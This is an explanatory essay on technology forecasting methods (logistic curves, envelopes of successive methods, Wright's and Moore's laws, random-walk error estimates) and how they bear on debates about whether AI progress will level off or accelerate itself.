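# S-curves, heavy-tailed task difficulty and the reach of general tools in forecasts of AI progress

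## The question and the terms it needs

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) depend on how forecasters think technologies improve. Many expect AI to follow the pattern of earlier technologies, in which a method improves quickly, levels off, and leaves the work it cannot do to other methods. Others expect AI to depart from that pattern because AI systems can do research, and research improves AI systems. Forecasters who expect AI to level off usually put the automation of most human work decades away, while those who expect it to speed up its own development may put it within a few years.

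Suppose one AI model drafts contracts, translates them and writes working software, each about as well as a competent professional, but fails at projects that take a person several months. Will it, or a successor a few years later, do nearly all the work people now do for pay, or will it get somewhat better at what it already does while the rest still requires other tools?

Similar optimism about chess machines proved wrong. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, the economist Robin Hanson recalled that people in the 1960s expected a machine that could solve chess to be capable of anything. They had underestimated how many kinds of task there are. But programmers built chess machines for chess, so success at chess carried little information about contracts or translation. A system that handles many unrelated tasks after one course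 of training is better evidence of generality. If most tasks draw on a few shared abilities, such as learning from what other people have written, a machine that reaches the human level on those abilities should start to succeed at many tasks at about the same time.

### Claims that can come apart

The case for a stall usually bundles three claims:

1. Every technology's performance levels off.
2. Task difficulty is heavy-tailed: tasks differ so much in difficulty that plenty of hard ones remain after the easy ones have fallen.
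3. No single tool captures most of the value, so progress consists of many tools for many purposes.

Each of these claims can be true while the others are false, but people who hold one tend to hold them all, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence for the others.

A technology can level off far above what its users need, as phone screens did once their dots became too small for the eye to separate. A limit matters to the forecast only if it is below the ability that the tasks in question require, and we can't infer how high a limit is from the fact that it exists. Many hard tasks can also remain while the tool improves at full speed. Each doubling of ability then lets the tool do a further share of them, but this steady progress looks like a stall because the list is so long. Value can spread over many tools even if none of them ever stops improving, because buyers want different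 things. It can also collect in one tool that stopped improving long ago, if nothing else comes close.

The opposing claim is that AI that does AI research accelerates itself. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad points out that exponential growth, which has a constant doubling time, is often too slow for what people have in mind. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% a year and twenty years if the quantity doubles every two years. Most writers on the subject therefore use "accelerates" to mean that each doubling takes less time than the one before.

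Self-acceleration could occur even if the three claims are true. Every method of building AI may level off, but AI systems doing the research may find the next method sooner. Task difficulty may be heavy-tailed, but AI's ability may still grow fast enough to reach the hardest tasks. Self-acceleration does require AI to be good at one particular kind of work, AI research. Each round of improvements must also speed up research more than the growing difficulty of finding further improvements slows it, and Thorstad disputes this condition.

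### Where the argument began

The British mathematician I. J. Good stated the claim in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965, sometimes dated to 1966). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and the result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He opens the paper by asserting that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Thorstad treats this argument as perhaps the best-known form of the singularity hypothesis, the idea that self-improving machines will bring a sharp break in human history.

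Good's reasoning is that better machines follow from good ones, but it leaves open how much better and how soon. Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated these questions in November and December 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog where both were then writing. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts; "foom" was their word for a very fast rise in one AI's abilities. Hanson held that effective tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, and that most of the value is in specific tools, so no single project would leap ahead of the world. Yudkowsky held, most directly in his post *Hard Takeoff* (2008), that an AI able to rewrite its own methods of thinking would either run out of improvements quickly or rise far past the human level, with little chance of anything in between.

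They also disagreed about the size of the jump, partly because they measured it differently. Hanson estimated that Yudkowsky's scenario required one AI to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude (factors of ten) within roughly a week. Yudkowsky answered that some years of work would bring the AI to a critical point, and that two to six orders of magnitude would take it from there to advanced nanotechnology, with more growth afterwards. He thought that correcting the visible waste in human scientific thinking would alone yield three. Hanson then explained that he was measuring total capacity to do things, which is close to economic output. A thousandfold gain in the speed of thought is very different from a thousandfold gain in output, so a debate about "growth in capability" can make little progress unless the participants specify which they mean.

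The gradual view has outlasted Hanson's scenario, in which the first powerful AIs would be software copies of human brains. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that machine learning has moved much faster than brain copying. According to the essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano took up the gradualist side with a 2018 post that revisited some of Hanson's arguments and added new ones.

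### Curves, tails and lumps

An S-curve, also called a logistic curve or sigmoid, describes growth that is nearly exponential at first, slows after a midpoint (the inflection point) and levels off as it approaches a ceiling. Physics, cost or demand can set the ceiling. For weed spreading over a pond, it is the whole surface. If the weed starts at 1% of the pond and initially doubles each week, an S-curve gives about 2.0%, 3.9% and 7.5% coverage after one, two and three weeks, while pure exponential growth gives 2%, 4% and 8%. These figures are too close to tell apart by measuring a real pond. By the seventh week, the S-curve reaches 56%, while the exponential reaches 128%, which is more than the whole pond.

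The limit to world population is harder to see than the edge of a pond. Population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, at a pace that looked exponential or faster for much of the century. Thorstad cites a well-known 1960 model whose curve, if it had continued, would have reached an infinite population in 2026. He compares it with a 2019 United Nations projection that levels off at around 11 billion by 2100. The example shows how badly an extrapolation can fail, but it doesn't help us find the ceiling of another curve, and announcing a ceiling too early is the same kind of error.

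A distribution has a heavy tail if the frequency of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially, so that they stay common enough to matter. Human height has a thin tail. If men average 175 cm with a standard deviation of 7 cm, a bell curve puts about one in 740 above 196 cm and about one in a billion above 217 cm. City sizes have a heavy tail. In many countries, doubling the size threshold roughly halves the number of cities above it, so a country with 64 cities of more than 100,000 people would have about 32 above 200,000, 16 above 400,000 and one above 6.4 million.

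The tail index measures how heavy such a tail is, and a lower index means a heavier tail. It is the exponent of a power law (a Pareto distribution), so raising the threshold tenfold divides the share of cases above it by 10 to the power of the index. For cities the index is close to 1. Here *k* is the index for task difficulty and *a* is the index for the value of tools. Small differences in *k* greatly change the share of very long tasks. Among tasks that take a person more than an hour, the share that take more than a hundred hours is one in 10,000 if *k* is 2, one in 100 if *k* is 1, and one in 10 if *k* is 0.5.

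A general tool is a method or system that is useful for many kinds of task without being rebuilt for each. A spreadsheet program is fairly general, since accountants, biologists and wedding planners can all use the same one, while tax software is specific. A chess program and a translation program that have to be trained separately are two specific tools, even if they share a training method.

Lumpiness is the degree to which total progress comes from a few large advances rather than many small ones. The term is Hanson's, and he uses it to explain why he doubts that one AI project would get far ahead of the others. *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* argues that this could happen only if advances arrive in unusually large packages. His example of low lumpiness is railway locomotives. As he remembers the record of the best engine at each date since about 1800, progress was uneven, but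 even the biggest jumps were a small fraction of the total gain. He has also proposed testing the lumpiness of AI progress by checking whether citations in machine learning are more concentrated on a few papers than citations in other fields. He concedes that if citations follow an advance's rank within its field rather than its size, every field will look equally lumpy regardless of how lumpy its progress is.

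How lumpy progress looks also depends on what one measures. A reader replied under the same post that the first nuclear bomb took many small improvements, none of which alone added to the explosive yield. Yield then went from zero to 22 kilotons in one step.

Both tasks and advances can be lumpy. Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) distinguishes the two kinds of lumpiness while discussing a report by Eric Drexler, who expects advanced AI to consist of many separate services. A task lump is a set of tasks that one system does much more efficiently than several systems would. Large task lumps could coexist with smooth progress if, for example, one general tool got a little better every month.

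### Ability, coverage and adoption

People often use "AI progress" to mean any of three quantities. Ability is the difficulty of the hardest tasks a system can do. Coverage is the share of people's working hours spent on tasks that a tool of a given ability can do. Adoption is how many people or firms use the tool.

Measuring ability requires a scale of difficulty, and the usual one is the time a skilled person needs for the task. The scale is rough, since multiplying two fifty-digit numbers takes a person a long time and a computer almost none, but it allows one number to summarise a model's ability. That number is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model may finish them in minutes.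 Where errors are serious, a 50% success rate is of little use, and the horizon at 80% or 99% reliability will be shorter. The horizon also depends on the kind of task, so one measured on software is a poor guide to performance in surgery.

To calculate a model's coverage from its ability, we need to know how the work is distributed across tasks of different lengths. Suppose an office has 100 hours of work: sixty tasks of half an hour each, ten of three hours, and one of forty hours. A model that can do any task up to one hour long handles 60 of the 71 tasks, or 85%, but its coverage is only 30% because those tasks take up 30 of the 100 hours. Now suppose the model's ability doubles every year. For simplicity, we also assume that it always succeeds at tasks up to its limit and always fails at longer ones.

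| Year | Longest task the model can do | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 30% |
| 1 | 2 hours | 30% |
| 2 | 4 hours | 60% |
| 3 | 8 hours | 60% |
| 4 | 16 hours | 60% |
| 5 | 32 hours | 60% |
| 6 | 64 hours | 100% |

Someone who tracked only coverage would have reported a plateau from the second year to the fifth, while ability grew eightfold. A real economy has tasks of every length, which would smooth out the steps, but coverage would still flatten eventually however fast ability grew, because it cannot pass 100%. The same holds for the score on any fixed test. A flattening share of solved tasks is therefore weak evidence that ability is flattening, though people regularly confuse the two. It is also a mistake to infer rising coverage from rising ability, since ability can double year after year with no visible effect on the office's work.

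The share of a profession's work that a tool does also depends on how many firms have adopted it, and adoption takes time. If a tool covers 60% of the hours in an accounting firm and one firm in ten uses it, the tool does 6% of the profession's work. If nine firms in ten use it, the figure rises to 54%, even though the tool has not improved. Because the number of firms is finite, adoption tends to follow an S-curve too, and a slowdown in new customers may only mean that most firms have already signed up.

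Expert surveys show how easily these quantities are confused. Hanson told AI Impacts that AI researchers give much later dates when asked when most people will lose their jobs than when asked when computers will be able to do almost everything. By his recollection, the dates for job loss are about twice as far off. He took this as a sign that the answers are unreliable, reasoning that if computers can do everything more cheaply, employers will use them. He may be right, but the respondents could also be sensibly allowing for the years firms take to reorganise around a new tool. The survey answers alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

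## How a technology's progress saturates and another takes over

### The logistic equation

Weed spreads fastest over a pond when there is already a good deal of it and still plenty of open water. The logistic equation puts this into symbols:

dx/dt = r x (1 − x/L)

Here x is the growing quantity, dx/dt is the speed at which it grows, and L is its ceiling. The constant r is the relative growth rate at the start, when the ceiling has little effect. The product r x makes growth proportional to what already exists, and on its own would give exponential growth. The bracket is the fraction of L that remains. It is close to 1 while x is small and falls to zero as x approaches L, so growth slows to a stop.

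With a ceiling L of 100 and r at 10% a year, x grows by 0.099 a year when x is 1, by 2.5 when it is 50, and by 0.099 again when it is 99. Growth peaks at L/2, the inflection point, because x(1 − x/L) is zero at x = 0 and x = L, and rises and falls symmetrically in between.

To find x at any date, it helps to compare what has grown with what remains. Call this ratio y, so that y = x/(L − x). Its rate of change is L/(L − x)² times dx/dt, and substituting the logistic equation for dx/dt leaves dy/dt = r y. The ratio therefore grows exponentially forever, although x itself levels off. Solving for x gives

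x(t) = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where t₀ is the date of the inflection point. At 10% a year, the climb from a tenth of the ceiling to nine tenths takes about 44 years.

The S-curve equation is little help in finding a ceiling early. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) calculates that the matching exponential runs 15% above the S-curve only when the S-curve has reached 13% of its ceiling. If the data are good enough to reveal a gap of that size and still fit an exponential, the ceiling must be at least seven or eight times the present level, but it could be a thousand times. Modis also fitted an S-curve to two thousand years of world population, which covered only the early part of the curve, and gives an uncertainty of up to 75% either way on the ceiling. *Beyond S-curves* (Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues, 2022) notes that the fit becomes reliable when most of the growth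 is over, by which time few people still need the forecast.

### Why growth slows

The equation includes a ceiling but not its cause, and the cause matters for forecasting. Some ceilings come from physical facts that research can't change. For example, a propeller loses efficiency once its blade tips approach the speed of sound.

Other limits come from a particular design. Engineers can run out of good ways to improve one arrangement of parts while a different arrangement of much the same parts still has room for improvement. Clayton Christensen's *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S‐Curve. Part II* (1992) found that newcomers to the disk-drive industry had an advantage over established firms in making such rearrangements, but not in developing better components.

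Progress can also slow because each gain requires more research than the last. Suppose each doubling of performance takes four times as much research as the one before. On a constant budget, if the first doubling takes a year, the next three take 4, 16 and 64 years, which looks like a ceiling. If the budget quadruples every year, every doubling takes one year, and the same technology seems to improve exponentially. No budget quadruples for long, but the example shows why it matters whether a graph plots performance against time or against research effort.

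Finally, a market can fill up. Once every household that wants a washing machine has one, people buy only replacements, even if much better machines are possible. More money would remove a cost limit, at least for a while, but it would not remove a physical limit and would do little to expand a full market.

### Adoption curves and performance curves

The best evidence for S-curves concerns adoption. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches fitted logistic curves to the share of American corn acreage planted with hybrid seed. Benson and Magee (2018) write in *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* that nearly all modern theories of adoption include a curve of this shape.

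In 1971, J. C. Fisher and R. H. Pry turned the pattern into a general model of substitution, in which the ratio of the new technology's market share to the old one's grows exponentially. If that ratio starts at 1 to 99 and doubles every two years, the new technology's market share takes about 13 years to grow from 1% to 50%, and another 13 to reach 99%.

Solar and wind power are a current example. Kleidon, Lesch and Conser (2025), in *Electricity in international comparison*, divided solar and wind output by that of all other sources, because this ratio gives a straight line on a logarithmic axis if the share of solar and wind grows logistically. In Germany the line has been roughly straight for 25 years. The method also works for China, even though total generation there rose from just over 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2000 to more than 10,000 in 2024. That growth raised the ceiling on the amount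 of solar and wind power about tenfold but left the ceiling on their share unchanged.

We know that ceiling is 100% before looking at any data, but we don't know a comparable limit in advance for the speed of an aircraft or the cost of a calculation.

In 1986, the management consultant Richard Foster claimed that a technology's performance follows an S-curve when plotted against the research effort put into it. Gans, Kearney and colleagues (2020) explain his reasoning in *Choosing Technology*. At first, researchers learn, experiment and fail, so effort brings little measurable gain. Once they can exploit what they have learned, each unit of effort brings much more. Eventually they approach the technology's physical or design limits, and the returns shrink.

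Forecasters who expect AI's ability to level off need the claim that a technology's performance levels off when its adoption does, but the record of hybrid corn does not support it. By about 1960 nearly all American corn was hybrid, yet yields per acre have roughly tripled since, as breeders improved the hybrids and farmers changed how they grew them.

Adoption can follow an S-curve even when neither technology's performance levels off. Benson and Magee assume that performance improves exponentially, at rates that earlier work put between 3.1% and 65% a year depending on the technology. They propose that adoption takes off when the new technology catches up with the old. Their cases are music and video delivered over the internet, which they compare with CDs and DVDs sent by post according to how much a dollar could deliver. Suppose the new technology starts out ten times worse but improves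 by 40% a year, while the old one improves by 3%. It catches up after seven and a half years. Customers then switch slowly at first, then quickly, until few are left to switch, which gives adoption its S-shape.

People who forecast technology often confuse a technology's performance with its adoption or the interest in it. Glavackij and colleagues label the vertical axis of their S-curve a "technology-performance indicator" and give the adoption rate and the number of news articles as examples. They then forecast the number of scientific papers in a field. That may be a sensible proxy for interest, but a field can lose its novelty while its technology keeps improving. The confusion has practical consequences because growth curves remain a popular forecasting method, as Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) found in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, a review of 25 studies.

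Foster's own claim should be judged by statistical tests of direct measurements of performance. Gans and colleagues also object to his reasoning because his curve depends on when people choose to stop exploring and start exploiting. In the late 2000s, for example, two electric-car companies, Better Place and Tesla, both relied on lithium-ion batteries. Better Place built its business around existing batteries, with stations where drivers could swap an empty one for a full one. It sold fewer than 1,500 cars and went into liquidation in 2013. Tesla began with an expensive sports car and kept developing the battery. The cost of lithium-ion batteries fell by 90% between 2010 and 2018.

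Gans and colleagues take this to suggest that strategy, not physics, limits long-run performance. The case supports the narrower claim that one firm's progress can flatten because the firm stopped exploring, even though the technology could still improve a lot. A physical limit may well exist at some higher level of performance, but we can't locate it from the history of two car companies.

### When one method follows another

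Even if Foster is right that every method saturates, the performance of the best available method can grow exponentially for a very long time, provided new methods with higher ceilings keep arriving. The line along the tops of the successive curves is called the envelope. If each ceiling is m times the last and a new method arrives every T years, the envelope grows by a fraction m^(1/T) − 1 a year.

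If each new method raises the ceiling tenfold and one arrives every 15 years, the envelope grows by about 17% a year. If one arrives every 30 years, it grows by about 8%. Over sixty years, the first sequence multiplies performance by 10,000 and the second by 100. Threefold steps every 15 years also give about 8% a year, so smaller steps can match larger ones if they come more often.

For the envelope to look smooth, each new method must overtake the old one at about the time the old one flattens. If the new method comes late, there is a plateau, which may last years or decades. Perfect measurements of the current method would give its early growth rate, its ceiling and the date of its inflection point, but no information about when the next method will arrive or how good it will be. Over several generations, the arrival rate of new methods determines the trend, so a forecaster can be right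 that today's method is about to saturate and still be wrong about the next thirty years.

The airspeed record is a case where the succession stopped. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay, attributes the record to three or four generations of technology, beginning with propellers and turbojets. Engineers improved each one until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. In the essay's admittedly rough account, the last generation was the ramjet, an engine that uses its own forward speed to compress the incoming air, and it reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h. The American SR-71, whose engines worked partly as turbojets and partly as ramjets, set that record in 1976. A propeller aircraft had reached 755 km/h in 1939, so the record rose by about 4% a year over those 37 years, but it has not risen in the fifty years since.

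Flight faster than the 3,500 km/h record is physically possible. The X-15, a rocket plane launched from under the wing of a bomber, flew at more than 7,000 km/h in 1967, but the record covers only aircraft that take off under their own power. According to the essay, nobody had the economic or regulatory will to develop anything better. Even a complete understanding of jet engines would not have been enough to predict this without knowing what governments and airlines were prepared to pay for.

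Forecasters make the opposite mistake too. The same essay recounts how official projections of solar power expected yearly additions to level off, but growth continued at the same rate. For trends with unknown causes, it recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a process will on average continue for about as long as it already has. In 1976, seventy years after the first official airspeed record, that rule would have wrongly predicted about another seventy years of rising records. One miss doesn't refute a rule about averages, but it is a reason to prefer knowledge of the buyers and the physics when it is available.

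### The dispute between Kurzweil and Modis

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made stacked S-curves part of his case for a technological singularity in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). According to Modis, Kurzweil accepts that individual methods saturate early but argues that new ones will keep replacing them indefinitely, so overall progress will continue to grow exponentially.

Theodore Modis, a physicist who makes forecasts with S-curves, objects that the envelope is itself an S-curve. In his scheme, the component curves are small and short near the beginning and end of the large one, and biggest and longest in the middle. His examples are the discovery of the stable chemical elements, which came in four phases over three centuries, and the spread of Italian railways, which came in three waves. But there are only so many stable elements to discover and useful places to lay track in Italy, so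 both examples resemble the share of corn acreage more than they resemble performance.

According to Modis, Kurzweil replies that the envelope will level off, but only after the singularity, when it no longer matters to the argument. This is a fair reply to the claim that a ceiling exists, but it does not show that the ceiling is far away. To show that, Kurzweil needs evidence that new methods will keep arriving.

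Modis tries to show that the ceiling is near. He argues that a process below a tenth of its ceiling cannot yet seriously affect society, much as a seedling below a tenth of its final height may still be eaten by a rabbit. He concludes from American oil production, transistor counts and world population that a trend that has begun to matter and still looks exponential is at 7% to 13% of its ceiling. If so, it can grow at most fourteenfold before reaching that ceiling.

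The upper bound is the weak part of the argument. An exponential fit only shows that the ceiling is not close, so the bound rests on the seedling assumption and the three examples. Modis took the ceiling for transistor counts from another forecast, Gordon Moore's expectation of three more generations of chips. Fracking has since raised American oil output to new records, and fitting a curve to past output cannot predict the effect of a new method like this. Modis also put the ceiling for internet use at 72% of Americans and 33% of people outside the United States and the European Union. Use has gone far beyond both figures, though he did expect a second wave of growth after about a decade.

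Modis and Kurzweil even drew on the same data for the largest envelope, the pace of change in history. Modis compiled 28 milestones from the Big Bang to the internet, and Kurzweil used them in his book as evidence of acceleration. Kurzweil's chart has logarithmic scales on both axes, and the writer Kevin Kelly objected on his blog, The Technium, that such a chart puts the singularity at "now" whenever someone draws it. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), Modis fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve to the milestones. The logistic curve stood at 50.1% of its ceiling in 1990, almost exactly at the inflection point. From there the exponential curve predicts ever faster change, while the logistic curve predicts a slowdown.

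Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, narrowed the list to 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire to AI in 2023. He treats them all as equally important and scores each by how soon the next one followed. He finds that the scores are now near their peak and that the next milestone of comparable importance should come around 2050 to 2052. He says the fit depends mainly on the six latest milestones, from the Renaissance onward. He also concedes that people remember recent events better than remote ones, which alone could make milestones seem more frequent towards the present, though he thinks people would still remember the very greatest.

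Modis had earlier expected AI to arrive by 2033, but he now dates its arrival ten years earlier. His method easily accommodates such a miss because a shorter gap raises the score of the preceding milestone, the internet, and Modis then refits the curve.

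## What records of measured technologies show about curves and jumps

### Long waits and sudden steps

Records of measures such as a lamp's light per watt or a printer's dots per square inch allow a direct test of Foster's claim that a technology's performance follows an S-curve. The marketing scholars Sood and Tellis concluded that improvement is sporadic, with long periods of no progress followed by large spurts. Gas-discharge lighting, for example, stagnated for almost twenty years and fell behind arc-discharge lighting, which improved every few years. Then a large improvement put gas discharge ahead again, so it would have been a mistake to treat the flat stretch as the top of an S-curve.

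Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, built a forecasting model on this idea, called Step And Wait, and compared it with the alternatives. The model keeps performance flat until the next step, and estimates the size of that step and the wait before it from the technology's own history and those of the other technologies in the study. For 25 technologies in six markets, from outdoor lighting to car batteries, they recorded the performance of the best product on sale each year, which gave 804 yearly readings. They withheld the last five years of each record, fitted each model to the rest, and compared its forecasts with the withheld readings.

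The table gives the median error across the technologies. The errors are differences between logarithms, so an error of 0.24 means the forecast was off by a factor of about 1.27.

| Forecasting rule | Median error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Step And Wait | 0.20 | factor of 1.22 |
| No change at all | 0.24 | factor of 1.27 |
| S-curve (logistic) | 0.27 | factor of 1.31 |
| Exponential | 0.45 | factor of 1.57 |

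The S-curve comfortably beat the exponential, but assuming no change for five years beat them both, which weakens the support for Foster. An S-curve near its ceiling also forecasts almost no change, so the S-curve may have scored well because many of the technologies were between steps. Incandescent bulbs improved by about 12% per step, with an average wait of nearly twenty years, so "no change" is a very good five-year forecast for them. Magnetic storage improved by about 42% every fifteen months, and at that pace "no change" would be off by a factor of four after five years.

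The steps are partly a product of the method. The best product on sale changes only when a firm launches a better one, and Sood and colleagues assume that nothing improves in between. Their data would therefore show steps even if the engineering advanced smoothly. The S-curve's failure to beat "no change" is harder to dismiss, although it rests on a single five-year window. For some technologies, no method worked well. When the researchers added information such as the number of rival technologies, Step And Wait's median error fell to 0.13, but none of the eight models that used this information predicted the efficiency of LEDs to within a factor of three.

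### Moore's law and Wright's law

Intel co-founder Gordon Moore observed that the number of transistors on a chip doubled every year at first and later every two years. Sood and colleagues found that most of the technologies they studied improved far more slowly. Even magnetic storage took 28 months to double. Researchers who study technology costs use "Moore's law" more broadly, for any cost that falls by a constant percentage a year, including small percentages such as that for beer.

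Wright's law makes cost depend on experience instead of time. The American engineer Theodore Wright proposed it in 1936 after studying the cost of aeroplanes:

C = B Q^(−w)

C is the cost of one unit, Q is the number of units that manufacturers have made so far, B is the cost of the first unit, and w measures how quickly they learn. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). If w is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. A product that costs $100 at 1,000 units will cost $80 at 2,000, $64 at 4,000 and about $51 at 8,000.

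Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six forecasting rules on the costs of 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They fitted each rule to the data up to a past date and compared its forecasts with the later costs, a method called hindcasting. Wright's law did best, and Moore's law came close behind. A rule combining the two laws fitted past costs well, but it forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison. An S-curve could have the same problem, because its ceiling is an additional parameter that can fit chance variation in past data.

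None of the six rules has a ceiling, so Nagy and colleagues did not test exponentials against S-curves. They did show that forecasters can predict costs reasonably well using rules without a ceiling. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules.

Wright's and Moore's laws perform so similarly because production usually grows exponentially. If Q grows in proportion to e^(gt), Wright's law makes cost fall in proportion to e^(−wgt), a constant percentage a year. Suppose that w is 0.32 and that cumulative production doubles every three years, roughly the pace of solar panels when Nagy and colleagues wrote. Cost then falls by 20% every three years, or about 7% a year, and a forecaster could use either law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) confirms that the two laws' forecasts tend to miss in the same direction and by similar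 amounts.

The laws make different predictions when production stops growing. Imagine an industry that has made 5,000 machines and can sell only 1,000 more a year. Its next doubling of experience takes five years, the one after that ten, and the next twenty. Under Wright's law each doubling still cuts the cost by 20%, but on a graph against time the improvement seems to level off. A full market could therefore flatten a performance curve even if engineers were far from any physical limit. Nagy and colleagues had too few cases of this kind to tell whether this happens, because production grew roughly exponentially in almost all their series.

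### How quickly forecasts go wrong

Even a correct trend is of limited use without an estimate of how far the future may stray from it. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, supply one by treating the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is its average yearly change (the drift), and n is a random shock. Shocks are permanent in this model, so a bad year raises the starting point for every later year. In a model with a fixed trend line, the cost would return to the line.

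If a forecaster estimates the drift from m past yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error is

K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

K is the typical size of a yearly shock. The term τ comes from future shocks and would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. The term τ²/m comes from misjudging the drift, an error that adds up each year. The fraction in the middle accounts for uncertainty about K and is close to 1 unless m is small.

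If a technology's cost has been falling by about 10% a year, with shocks of about 10% a year, the central forecast is that in ten years it will cost 37% of what it costs now. With thirty years of history, the typical error is a factor of about 1.5, which gives a range of 25% to 54%. With only five years, the error is a factor of about 2.2 and the range is 17% to 80%. A short record of rapid progress is therefore compatible with very different futures, even if the trend never changes.

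Farmer and Lafond made more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to twenty years ahead, each based on only five past changes. After they adjusted for the tendency of good years to follow good years, the errors grew with time much as the model predicts. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless. The price of solar modules fell from about $1,910 per watt in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013 (both in 2013 dollars), and the method gave only about a 5% chance that it would be no lower in 2030 than in 2013.

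This also helps explain why exponential trends have a good record for costs but a poor one in Sood and colleagues' test. Progress made in irregular steps can still have a fairly steady average rate over decades. Costs can also change every year, as manufacturers waste less material or buy better machines, while the best product on the market may stay the same for a decade.

Farmer and Lafond's sample favours technologies that keep improving. They began with 66 and dropped 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant, among them petrol, American corn and nuclear electricity. Because they applied this filter to each complete record, it could remove a technology that had improved for some years and then got worse, a reversal that a forecaster at the time could not have known about. Many of the records are also short. Much of the chemical data comes from a book that the Boston Consulting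 Group published in 1972, so any later plateau in polystyrene is missing. Farmer and Lafond report that leaving out various series made little difference to their results, but that can't make up for years missing from nearly all the series. Their findings are good evidence that a trend which has lasted for a while will probably last another decade, but much weaker evidence about ceilings.

More recent comparisons also give little support to the S-curve as a forecasting tool. Glavackij and colleagues compared it with ARIMA, a standard statistical method that projects a series from its own recent values and changes. On counts of scientific papers, the two were about equally accurate for most fields, but for a small group of emerging technologies the S-curve's percentage errors were about a hundred times larger than ARIMA's. In a 2021 comparison of cost forecasts for six energy technologies,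 reviewed by Tsai and colleagues, all the methods tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall.

### Why early data do not show the ceiling

Suppose x grows exponentially and measured performance is

f = x / (1 + x/L)

where L is the ceiling. This is the logistic curve in another form, and f reaches half of L when x equals L. The table compares two technologies that are identical except that one has a ceiling ten times as high.

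| x | f if the ceiling is 100 | f if the ceiling is 1,000 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.76 | 4.98 | 4% |
| 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 | 8% |
| 20 | 16.7 | 19.6 | 15% |
| 100 | 50 | 91 | 45% |

At x = 5, the difference is smaller than the error in most measurements of technology. If x doubles every year, the two technologies look nearly the same at that point but differ greatly a little more than four years later.

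Irregular growth makes it hard to detect an approaching ceiling early. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the logarithm of the cost of a transistor fell by about 0.50 a year, with yearly shocks of about 0.24. If a measure of performance started growing at that rate, with shocks of that size, and followed a logistic curve towards a ceiling, its growth would have slowed only from 0.50 to 0.475 by the time it reached 5% of the ceiling. If the slowdown stayed at that size, it would take about 370 years of data to distinguish it from chance by the usual statistical standard. For the slowdown at 20% of the ceiling, it would take about 23 years, and for the slowdown at 50%, when only one more doubling is possible, about four.

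Forecasters who know that growth must reach a ceiling are tempted to place it just beyond the latest data point. The best-known case is the solar forecasts in the *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency's yearly report. These official projections repeatedly showed yearly additions leveling off or even declining slightly. Astral Codex Ten reproduces a chart by A. E. Hoekstra that compares them with the capacity countries installed. Total solar capacity rose from roughly 40 gigawatts in 2010 to around 2,000 in 2024, or about 32% a year. If yearly installations grow at that rate, someone who expects them to stay flat for five years will forecast 5 times the current year's installations, but the actual total will be about 12 times.

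The agency describes its projections as scenarios that follow from stated government policies, not as predictions. That is a reasonable defence of any one edition, but it is less convincing for a long run of misses in the same direction, since readers would have done better by extending the trend instead. The same essay gives a similar example from United Nations projections of birth rates, which repeatedly showed declines slowing soon, although the declines continued at much the same pace.

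### How to measure a jump

If the next advance is very large, a trend will predict it poorly, whether or not the trend has a ceiling. One measure of a jump's size is how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same gain. The result depends heavily on which earlier rate one chooses.

The size of a technological jump, measured in years of earlier progress, can depend heavily on the period used to calculate the earlier rate, as explosives show. Weight for weight, black powder has about half the power of TNT, and the best chemical explosives of 1945 had about 1.6 times its power, roughly a threefold gain in a thousand years. The plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki had about 4,500 times the power of its own weight in TNT. At the average exponential rate of the previous thousand years, that jump was equal to about 6,800 years of progress. But almost all of the earlier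 gain came in the last hundred years of that period, after chemists discovered nitroglycerine. At the rate of those hundred years, the same jump was equal to about 680 years of progress. Both figures are enormous, but a tenfold difference could determine whether a smaller advance counts as a jump.

The choice of what to measure matters as much. The first atomic bombs delivered less explosive power per dollar than TNT. The Manhattan Project spent about $2 billion and exploded three bombs in 1945, with a combined yield of around 60,000 tons of TNT. That is more than $30,000 per ton, when TNT cost a few hundred dollars a ton at most.

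Long gaps between products can also make ordinary progress look like a jump. In Sood and colleagues' data, optical discs improved by a factor of about 3.6 per step, with an average of almost eleven years between steps. Each step therefore delivered about eleven years of average progress at once.

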